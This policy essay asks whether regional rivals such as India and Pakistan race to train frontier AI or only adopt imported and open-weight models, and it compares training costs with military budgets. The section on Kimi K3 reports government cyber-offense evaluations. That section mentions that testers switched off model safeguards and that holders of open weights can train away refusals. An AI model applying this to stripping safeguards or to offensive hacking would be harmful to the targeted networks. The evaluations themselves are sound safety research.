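# Do Regional Rivals Race for Frontier AI, or Only for Imported and Open-Weight Applications?

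## What counts as racing for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world at a given date. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program, interpret pictures and answer questions, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as reading number plates. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. Governments elsewhere want the same capabilities, and some of them have hostile neighbours who want them too. A state can use a frontier model without building one, so whether these neighbours race each other for frontier AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build missiles, depends on how they get it.

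### From training to use

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights rather than someone else's. They run huge quantities of text, images and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Frontier training means training a model at the world's leading edge from scratch.

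Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. Anyone who holds the model's weights can do it. A hospital might use radiological images, and an army might use its own drone footage. Fine-tuning takes a good deal of human labour but much less computing than the initial training. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, which happens every time somebody asks it a question. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so one developer can pay for it once and everybody else can use copies.

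A state that does no frontier training can use those copies by renting access. The model stays in the developer's data centres, and the state's software sends it requests over the internet. The customer gets some of the best models on the market for a small initial outlay, but the developer or its government can end the arrangement. In June 2026, an American export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for every user in the world (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

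Another route is to buy a finished system, such as targeting software or a drone with the model already built in. The vendor has trained the model and done the engineering, and the buyer has to teach its people to use the product. The buyer gets an application, meaning a system that uses a model for a particular task, and may never have access to the model itself.

Finally, a state can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run on their own machines. It can fine-tune the model on secret data without showing that data to a foreign company, and it keeps its copy even if the developer later regrets the release. Woodward and Rogoyski, two University of Surrey researchers, regard open weights as a hedge because no producer government can switch them off. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, adds that the next generation may never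 be released openly, and that the largest models are of little use to a state without the chips to run them.

### Regional rivals and the three tests

Regional rivals are nearby states, other than the United States and China, that prepare for war or compete for standing with each other. Ukraine and Russia, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran have fought each other in the 2020s, so the pressure to match a rival ought to be strongest there. Israel and Iran share no border but can strike each other's territory. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia compete for investment and influence in the Gulf. South Korea, which trains its own models, faces North Korea across a fortified border. India is harder to classify because China is also its rival, and an Indian programme built in response to China would not be evidence of a race with Pakistan.

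"Race" is also a loose word. Two states that both want AI are not necessarily racing for the frontier, just as two states that both import fighter jets are not necessarily racing to design them. Two rivals are racing if both pass three tests.

A state passes the training test if it, or a company it hosts and supports, trains general-purpose models from scratch. Fine-tuning a downloaded model does not count, even if the result is branded as a national model. Training a small vision model that only recognises tanks does not count either, because the model is not general-purpose. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a borderline case. A distilled model can start from random weights, which technically counts as training from scratch. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot by itself advance the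 state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher.

A state passes the spending test if its programme costs at least about a tenth of what the leaders spend on theirs. The threshold is a convention, but it has some basis. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Together, these rates imply that a state with methods as good as the leaders' would be about a year behind with a tenth of their budget, and about two years behind with a hundredth. In practice the lag would be longer, because the leading laboratories have know-how that money alone does not buy.

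Other writers set the threshold by computation instead of spending. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies a country by whether a developer headquartered there has trained a frontier model as a Californian law defines it, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A fixed number of operations is easier to check than a share of the leaders' spending, but it becomes easier to reach each year, whereas a threshold based on spending rises as the leaders spend more.

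A state meets the reaction test if it starts, enlarges or speeds up its programme because of its rival's. Good evidence would be a budget that rises after the neighbour announces a model, or a planning document that cites the neighbour's programme as the reason. General hostility between the two states is not enough, and neither is a minister's speech about falling behind "the world". The state's beliefs about its rival's programme may matter more than the programme itself. AI progress is hard to observe from outside, unlike the construction of an aircraft carrier, so a state could react to a programme that hardly exists.

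### Why a national model is not yet a race

National prestige projects pass the training test fairly easily but fail the spending test by a wide margin. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, puts the cost of training a usable large language model from scratch at 8 to 14 million dollars on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 19 to 32 million on the older A100. Many middle-income governments could afford this. But even 32 million dollars is less than a tenth of the cost of any programme above 320 million, and frontier programmes cost from hundreds of millions to billions.

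The gap also affects wealthy countries. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier on estimated compute.

National model projects usually fail the reaction test because governments build them for reasons other than a rival's actions. Governments want a system that handles a language the market neglects, or one that their own officials can audit. They also want to show that the country can build a model, but they measure themselves against American or Chinese models, and much of the audience is at home. Brookings' Middle power AI agency, discussed below, warns against duplicating models for symbolic reasons when a government could adapt an existing one securely and cheaply. A prestige project could still pass the reaction test if one Gulf monarchy announced a model because the other had done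 so. With a small budget, however, they would be competing for status, and neither would get closer to the frontier.

### Two views of who can enter

Hardly anyone doubts that the United States and China lead. The disagreement is over whether any other state will join them.

On one view, frontier training belongs to the United States and China and will stay there, so regional states can only adopt what others build. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, report that the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models. They find no third state credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Money is only one obstacle, since power supplies take years to build and few people know how to do the research. Brookings' *Middle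 power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power, including states much richer than Pakistan or Iran, can match the two leaders across the whole chain from chips to applications. Near-frontier Chinese models that anyone can download also weaken the commercial case for training another. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, concludes that governments should import the best models, keep less capable ones at home as a reserve, and resist the urge to build at all costs. If he is right, a regional state that buys and downloads models is making a sensible choice, and its lack of a frontier programme does not show a lack of ambition.

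The opposing view is that more states will train frontier models, most simply because training is getting cheaper. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, developers in 2026 could spend single-digit millions of dollars to replicate a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. But the leaders benefit from the same progress, and a determined state can build what they call "last year's model". The dispute then depends on whether last year's model is good enough. It may well be for sorting security logs or reviewing code. But if an older model is good enough, the state can often download one for free, which weakens the reason to train its own even as the cost falls.

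A second group of writers expects, or at least hopes, that states will pool their money. Training is a fixed cost that partners can share, and each partner can then run its own copy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes this case for mid-sized economies that cannot close the computing gap on their own, and the related essay on the OECD's site adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a variant in which the United States leads an allied partnership. All of these schemes need partners who trust each other with a strategic asset, so India and Pakistan are not going to share a training run. A successful pool would add one bloc of friendly states to the race, but it would not change the position of regional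 rivals unless each joined a different bloc.

The strongest proposed motive for racing is fear of being cut off from American AI. Anton Leicht lays out the reasoning in *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June 2026 shutdown. If frontier AI confers a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can rely on American supply, then any reasonable country needs its own frontier model, whatever the price. Leicht, who writes on AI policy for countries other than the two leaders, has long doubted both premises but thinks events keep supporting them. He lets readers take the resulting plan, a joint project of liberal democracies, as either a proposal or proof that it cannot work.

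Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, in part because the United States could deny them its GPS signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same kind of duplication in AI. The satellite precedent supports the prediction of more entrants, but it is much weaker evidence for regional races, because Europe built Galileo out of concern about its supplier. A state that trained a frontier model for the same reason would pass the training and spending tests but fail the reaction test, because it would be responding to its supplier rather than its neighbour.

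### The older question about military AI

Before attention turned to large language models, scholars asked more broadly whether military AI favours rich states or spreads to everyone. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) made the argument that much later work builds on or resembles. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a limited task. He compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity, an enabling technology that goes into many weapons rather than a weapon itself.

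He asked how much money and organisational upheaval a military needs to adopt something new. The more it needs of either, the more slowly the innovation spreads and the longer the first adopter keeps its lead. AI's financial requirements were mixed. Algorithms are software and copy easily, but creating an advanced one takes a lot of hardware. Once trained, it runs on far less. So if the cost of computing shut out all but the wealthiest countries and companies, they would increase their advantage, and other states would obtain advanced AI only through trade, agreements or espionage.

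Horowitz then considered two possible futures. In the first, military AI grows out of commercial products, so companies spread the technology, rivals copy it quickly, and a lead is hard to keep. He thought this competition would look more like the late nineteenth-century contest over steel and chemicals, which involved half a dozen countries, than the space race between two governments. In the second, the important uses have no civilian counterpart. His main example was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Such systems would be hard to copy, and competition would concentrate among powers such as the United States, China and Russia.

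Since 2018, both of these futures have partly come true, with training concentrated in rich states while use has spread. Training has become so expensive that the most capable models come from two countries, the outcome Horowitz feared for states without large technology companies. His suggestion that firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might become leaders or fast followers has not come true at the frontier. But finished models have spread much as he expected commercial software to spread, and open weights have made copying them legal and almost free.

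Horowitz wrote that where technology spreads quickly, countries feel they have to "race just to keep up". Two neighbours can therefore be in a real arms race over AI-guided drones or targeting software while neither passes the training test. He also insisted that technology alone would not decide who gains the advantage. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and the Germans won the Battle of France because they had worked out a better way of combining them. A state that adopts AI well may gain more on its neighbour than one that spends the same money on a mediocre model.

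Horowitz left artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, outside his article. He noted only that being first to AGI would be decisive if the winner could lock in its lead, which he thought unlikely. Others take that possibility seriously enough to propose AGI deterrence, which means threatening a state's AGI project to prevent the state from gaining decisive power. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

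Conventional stability is the degree to which rivals lack incentives to start or widen a non-nuclear conflict. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability, the nuclear counterpart, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

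## What a frontier training programme costs and who can pay

The spending test compares a state's programme with the leaders', so it needs a figure for what the leaders spend. Published figures run from a few million dollars to hundreds of billions, largely because they cover different things. The lowest usually cover only the final training run, which produces the model's weights. A research programme also includes the experiments needed to plan that run, the researchers' pay, the data, and the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Building data centres costs even more, though a developer can rent them instead, and the same machines later serve paying customers. Whether only the United States and China can afford frontier AI depends on which of these costs a country has to pay.

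### The final run

Many dollar estimates for leading models trace back to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI's inputs. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing a 2024 study by Epoch AI's Ben Cottier and colleagues, say that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* draws on the same research to project that the leading training run will cost 1.1 billion dollars in 2026, up from half a billion in 2025, and 6.6 billion in 2028. The cluster of chips behind such a run would cost 5.7 billion dollars in 2026 and 20.6 billion in 2028. The run costs less than the cluster because it uses the chips for only a few months, while they last several years, so only part of their price counts towards it.

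On this projection, the cost of the run grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, well below the 3.5 used to set the threshold of a tenth. The slower rate makes little difference to the threshold, because a state with a tenth of the leaders' budget and equally good methods would trail them by about fourteen months instead of a year.

The 2026 figure is a forecast from November 2025, and developers seldom publish accounts for a single model, so it could be far from the true cost. Even at double the forecast price, many governments could pay for one run. Pakistan, for example, spent 11.9 billion dollars on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). A leading run at the forecast price would cost about 9 per cent of that.

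A state that paid only for the training run would still need to know what to run. It could skip much of the research needed to find out, but only after another developer had paid for that research. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, points out that following a known path is much easier and cheaper than finding one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed roughly equally well. Egan reports that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by distillation or through conversations between researchers.

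### Leicht's 500 billion dollars

Leicht tries to estimate the cost of the whole programme in *The Moonshot*. He thinks the widely quoted figure of a few million dollars for models such as DeepSeek R1 misleads governments, even if it is correct for the final training run. A frontier developer also runs its own coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) to speed up research, and it uses a great deal of computing on experiments. Training at scale, including the refinement after the main run, has become much more expensive since 2025. He is equally wary of comparisons with the American technology giants, because they buy chips to serve billions of users and a state project would have few users in its first years.

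His benchmark is the computing that one major American laboratory has already scheduled, about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. He puts the total cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, and the items he lists add up to about that.

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Billion dollars over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters and host regions on side | 80 |
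| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying parts of existing AI firms | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Sum of the items | 486–511 |

The estimate comes to 92,000 to 100,000 dollars per chip, including the building, the power connection and a premium for inexperience. The staff bill covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff. It is high because the project would have to match, in cash, the shares that American laboratories give their employees. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and data centres and his numbers might be off by a lot, though he trusts the order of magnitude.

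Part of this cost is specific to the coalition of democracies that Leicht has in mind. A single determined state might not buy up European AI firms, and an authoritarian one might spend little on electricity subsidies or payments to the towns next to its data centres. Without those two items, the total is still 380 to 405 billion dollars, or nearly 100 billion a year. Leicht told Reed (2026) in an interview that he expects the price to rise by about 100 billion dollars for every six months of delay.

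### Against six military budgets

In the United States, investors pay much of this cost because they expect frontier models to earn the money back. Anthropic raised 65 billion dollars in one funding round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, which is more than Israel or South Korea spends on its armed forces in a year. Leicht thinks capital markets elsewhere are too shallow for that, so governments would have to pay most of the cost. For states with hostile neighbours, the military budget is then a reasonable comparison, since it is the largest sum they already spend on keeping up with a rival.

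Leicht's total, spread evenly, is 125 billion dollars a year. The table compares this with SIPRI's figures for 2025. The GDP column is approximate because it uses the national incomes implied by SIPRI's percentages. The last column shows a tenth of the programme, 12.5 billion dollars a year, as a share of each military budget.

| State | Military spending, 2025 (billion dollars) | Full programme as a multiple of it | Full programme as a share of GDP | A tenth of the programme as a share of military spending |
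|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 92.1 | 1.4 | 3% | 14% |
| Saudi Arabia | 83.2 (estimate) | 1.5 | 10% | 15% |
| Israel | 48.3 | 2.6 | 20% | 26% |
| South Korea | 47.8 | 2.6 | 7% | 26% |
| Pakistan | 11.9 | 10.5 | 30% | 105% |
| Iran | 7.4 | 17 | 35% | 169% |

The full programme would cost each of the six more than its entire military budget. India comes closest to affording it, but would have to find 3 per cent of its national income on top of the 2.3 per cent it already spends on defence. Pakistan and Iran would each have to find about a third of their national income. States do sometimes spend at that level. SIPRI estimates that Ukraine spent 40 per cent of its GDP on its military in 2025, but Ukraine is fighting off an invasion.

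Iran's figure is the least certain. Dawn's *Pakistan’s defence spending rises 11pc as worldwide expenditure hits $2.89 trillion* quotes a SIPRI researcher who thinks Iran's official numbers probably understate its military spending. The true figure would have to be about seventeen times higher to cover the programme. The United Arab Emirates is missing from the table because SIPRI has no figure for it.

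The threshold of a tenth gives a different result. If Leicht's total fairly represents what one leading laboratory spends, India or Saudi Arabia could pass the spending test with about a seventh of its military budget. Israel and South Korea would need about a quarter of theirs, which would be painful but conceivable. Pakistan and Iran would need more than their entire military budgets. The threshold is also low. By Leicht's account, Anthropic pays its competitor xAI 1.25 billion dollars a month, or 15 billion a year, to rent a single cluster.

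India could pay for a serious programme and Pakistan could not, and the same goes for Israel and Iran. That makes a frontier race within either pair unlikely unless an outside power pays for the poorer side's programme. India and Pakistan have also put recent spending into weapons instead. SIPRI reports that after the fighting of May 2025, India raised its planned spending on military aircraft systems to 50 per cent above the original budget, and Pakistan ordered aircraft and missiles from China.

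### What the money does not buy

Meta is the usual example of why money alone is not enough. It will spend 125 billion dollars on chips in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and has offered researchers over 100 million dollars each, according to Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*. It is still failing to catch up. Its chip spending this year equals the annual cost of Leicht's programme, and Meta began with thousands of engineers, a working business and easy access to Nvidia.

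A state has to buy the chips from American companies, and Washington can block the sale. It also needs electricity and buildings, which take years to put in place. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht writes that earlier decisions determine today's balance: the clusters coming online in 2026 are far larger than those of 2024, and the most ambitious projects outside America promise only to match the capacity America had a year earlier.

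The United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which relies on Epoch AI data from 2025. The *Blueprint* puts the shares at about 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 5 per cent for the European Union. It converts the world's AI chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, and counts 1,079,000 in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together.

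These tallies cover only clusters that researchers could identify, so the real numbers are higher. They also count machines by location and not by who controls them, which matters for the American-designed data centres in the Gulf. To judge who can afford a frontier programme, a share of existing capacity is weaker evidence than a price, because it reflects only where companies have built so far. A rich state with a willing supplier could still build more. The 90 per cent is best read as a measure of how far behind a newcomer would start.

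### A run for about 15 million dollars

Mistral's newest model looks like a counterexample to all of this. The French company announced Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", on 6 October 2026. The company said it had built the model in two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips at its own data centres in Europe, according to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*. Running 4,000 chips around the clock for 60 days takes about 5.8 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of 2 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, the run would have cost about 12 to 17 million dollars. The *Blueprint* projects a cost roughly 60 to 100 times higher for the leading run of 2026.

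The sum covers only the use of the chips for two months. Mistral owns its data centres, and 4,000 chips would cost 370 to 400 million dollars at Leicht's price per installed chip. The sum also omits salaries, data, failed experiments and the earlier models that gave Mistral's engineers their experience. Mistral is still refining the model. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, "shows no sign of saturation", and more of it will need more computing. A month before the launch, the company had raised 3 billion euros. That amount, roughly two hundred times the rental value of the run, is a better guide to what it costs to keep a developer like Mistral going.

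Mistral says the model's benchmark scores make it one of the best open-weight models and "by far the best in Europe and the US". This is the company's own ranking, and it leaves out the closed American models at the top of the market. The Straits Times' report doesn't give the model's score on any index that also covers those models. Until an independent tester scores it on the same version of the same index as the leading models, nobody can say how close to frontier performance a developer can get with $15 million of chip time.

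Even so, the case seriously weakens the simplest version of the two-country claim. Mistral, valued at about 21 billion euros, a small fraction of the American leaders' valuations, trained a large general-purpose model on its own machines. A run of this size costs about as much as the usable national models priced in the study of Brazil and Mexico, and every state in the table could pay for it. But Mistral spent years hiring and raised billions before it could train a model this cheaply, and a regional state that copied only the run would be paying for just the last step of that process.

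### What governments build instead

Most governments have chosen something cheaper than a frontier programme. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) lists government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. It includes only projects with an explicit link to national strategic interests and a material amount of public money. The first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models.

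Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's co-authors, breaks those 50 projects down by training method. Of the 40 that disclose a method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from somebody else's open-weight model, and 4 do both. Just over half of the 40 therefore do some training from scratch, more than one would expect from the two-country view.

Sovereign models trained from scratch would pass the training test but fail on spending. In an August update, CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (individual weights), while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's national model, and it translates the canton's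 confidential documents better than a Meta model does.

Meta's Llama is the most common choice among projects that build on a foreign base model. Consensus Drift counts 36 uses of a named base model, including 14 of Llama, 7 of Mistral's models, 6 of Google's Gemma and 5 of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the Gulf, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started from Llama, and K2-Think, a flagship of its rival the United Arab Emirates, started from Qwen. Each state can present its model as a national achievement without having paid for the expensive first stage of training.

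Countries depend on foreign suppliers for more than model weights. CNAS found that more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, which may indicate a move towards self-reliance, but some projects could have partners that were not disclosed. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. It also observes that a government that builds a national data center to escape American cloud firms only shifts its dependence to another layer of the technology.

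Investment is also concentrated, with ten countries accounting for about 90 per cent of the disclosed total and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere the disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals overstate actual spending because they include announcements and signed contracts as well as money already spent. Even at face value, a few hundred million dollars is only a few per cent of the $12.5 billion a year that the spending test would require.

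By mid-2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. India had 11, more than any other country, and Pakistan appeared for the first time. The number of from-scratch models has roughly doubled every year, which CNAS attributes to governments' worry that foreign providers may cut them off. That worry is about suppliers rather than rivals, so it does not satisfy the reaction test.

### Sharing the bill

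Several states might be able to pay for a frontier programme that one could not. The *Blueprint* proposes a joint programme for "bridge powers", its term for mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources of their own. Its 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It accepts that none of these countries could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy, but claims that together they could build competitive models by pooling computing power, researchers and data. It argues that open-weight models are no substitute, partly because their licences may forbid military use, as the licence for Meta's Llama largely does.

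Only the premise about computing can be tested directly against costs. The EU already operates Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The *Blueprint* values these commitments at more than 20 billion euros. That would cover the leading cluster it projects for 2027, at 10.8 billion dollars, or even the one for 2028, at 20.6 billion. But the commitments are small compared with Leicht's estimate, since half a million chips are a sixth of his 3 million and 20 billion euros is about a twentieth of his budget. The proposal is affordable if reaching the frontier takes one big cluster and a successful training run, but badly underfunded if it also takes everything an American laboratory does between such runs.

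The authors concede that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably need significantly more investment, but deny that bridge powers have to match American spending in the short term. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which used clever engineering to produce models "below but comparable to" the frontier for less money. This is good evidence that a cheaper programme can get close to the frontier, but weak evidence that it can get there, since neither company has. Leicht would add that a close follower helps least when it is most needed, because if Washington one day keeps its best models to itself, followers can no longer learn from them or distil them, and the gap widens. If access stays open, a country can simply buy the better model.

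The *Blueprint* relies on a count of 87 leading researchers with ties to countries outside the two leaders, including people from those countries who now work in the United States. It suggests that an inspiring project with high salaries could bring them home, and Leicht's figure of 65 billion dollars for staff is a rough estimate of what the attempt would cost. The *Blueprint* takes Meta's troubles as evidence that a critical mass of leading researchers matters more than chips, which favours countries that can attract them. Silicon Continent cites the same troubles but asks why a European project would do better than a company that had both the chips and the money.

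The premise about data is the soundest, but it matters least because data costs little compared with chips. Most of the text that developers train on is public. The main expense is paying experts to label examples, and partners can share it.

For the rich democracies, willingness to pay is a bigger obstacle than affordability. Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and Canada together spent about 419 billion dollars on their armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI, and Leicht's 125 billion a year would be about 30 per cent of that. Leicht told Reed that such a group could afford the project, but that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share, because the venture has no clear customers and is exposed to American pressure. The precedents are also poor. According to Silicon Continent, France and Germany set out in 2005 to build a European rival to Google, but they disagreed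 and split it into two projects, both of which were gone by 2013.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that the same coalition start with something cheaper. Its members would pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, and bargain with Washington for guaranteed access to American models. If that failed, they could use the alliance to build their own models. guywj concedes that the Netherlands has gained almost no leverage from its machines so far, because the United States can retaliate in trade, finance and defence, and that Washington could split members off from this coalition as easily as from Leicht's. South Korea is the only state in the table of military budgets that appears in either plan, and Leicht doubts it would reliably join his.

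## Kimi K3 and what a military gets from downloadable models

A state that trains no models of its own can still run a very large one, and Kimi K3 is the clearest example. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened the model to users on 16 July 2026. It later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. India and Pakistan can download the same weights on the same day. If both did, neither would gain an advantage over the other, but both could become far more capable than before, provided that the model is good at military work and they can afford to run it.

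### What the British and American testers found

Hacking is one of the few military skills that outsiders can measure in a laboratory. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability while Moonshot was still the only company hosting the model, and published the results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

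One of their tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task starts from a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it completes, including crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and taking control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they like and can let them take over the target. K3 never reached that stage, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's score of 32 per cent therefore came entirely from partial progress, and an army that wanted to break in through this kind of flaw would still need a human expert to complete the attack.

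The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave K3 a foothold in the network and ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The table also includes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking before K3. The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

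| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so it shows only that K3 can sometimes complete all the steps. The network was also an easy target because it had no defenders, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers had planted a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They call the results preliminary,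 and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare capability, but a poor guide to what a foreign army could use, since it would normally rent the public version with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks, and a user who holds the weights can usually train away any remaining refusals. K3, though weaker, may therefore be more useful for offensive work to a state with no special arrangement with an American developer.

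### How many months behind

AISI has also measured the gap in months. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, written before K3's weights were released, it matched each open model to a closed model with similar performance and counted the time between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

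The short tasks and the simulated network give different lags because a short task tests one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does, while the network attack also requires the model to follow a plan over many hours. When a model stalls halfway through the attack, the score doesn't show whether the cause was poor hacking or poor planning. AISI puts less weight on the longer lag because it has few simulated networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

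A lag in months is a poor measure of how much ability is missing, because progress comes in jumps. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February 2026. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those advances. K3's result of zero out of 41 in July suggests that open models had not yet done so.

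In other kinds of work the gap can almost disappear. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on a science version of the same test it scored 38.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

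Developers choose which benchmarks to publish and can prepare a model for those tests. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion piece, compares benchmarks to take-home exams and says K3 disappointed in real use. Agent Arena ranks models by how real users' sessions turned out, which is harder to prepare for. K3.1 Pro ranked first there among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

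Part of the lag may also depend on American decisions. According to Semafor, the White House claims that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, though some AI experts doubt it. If the claim is right, Anthropic could widen the lag by stopping the distillation. Leicht sees this danger for any close follower.

### What it takes to run

K3's weights are free to download, but the machines that run them cost money. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. For the model to answer quickly, all of that must fit in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, uses only about 104 billion parameters for any one token. This greatly reduces the computing needed but not the memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

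Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-class chip, has 192 gigabytes of memory. A server usually has eight of them, or 1,536 gigabytes in total, which leaves very little room beyond the model's weights for the documents and conversations it is processing. Two servers are therefore a more realistic minimum, and their sixteen chips would cost about 1.5 to 1.6 million dollars at Leicht's price per installed chip. The weights alone would fill eighteen of the older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

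One such installation can serve only a limited number of people at once. Fifty would cost a ministry 75 to 80 million dollars, less than 1 per cent of Pakistan's military spending in 2025. So a state that could never afford a frontier programme could still run a model like K3 at scale.

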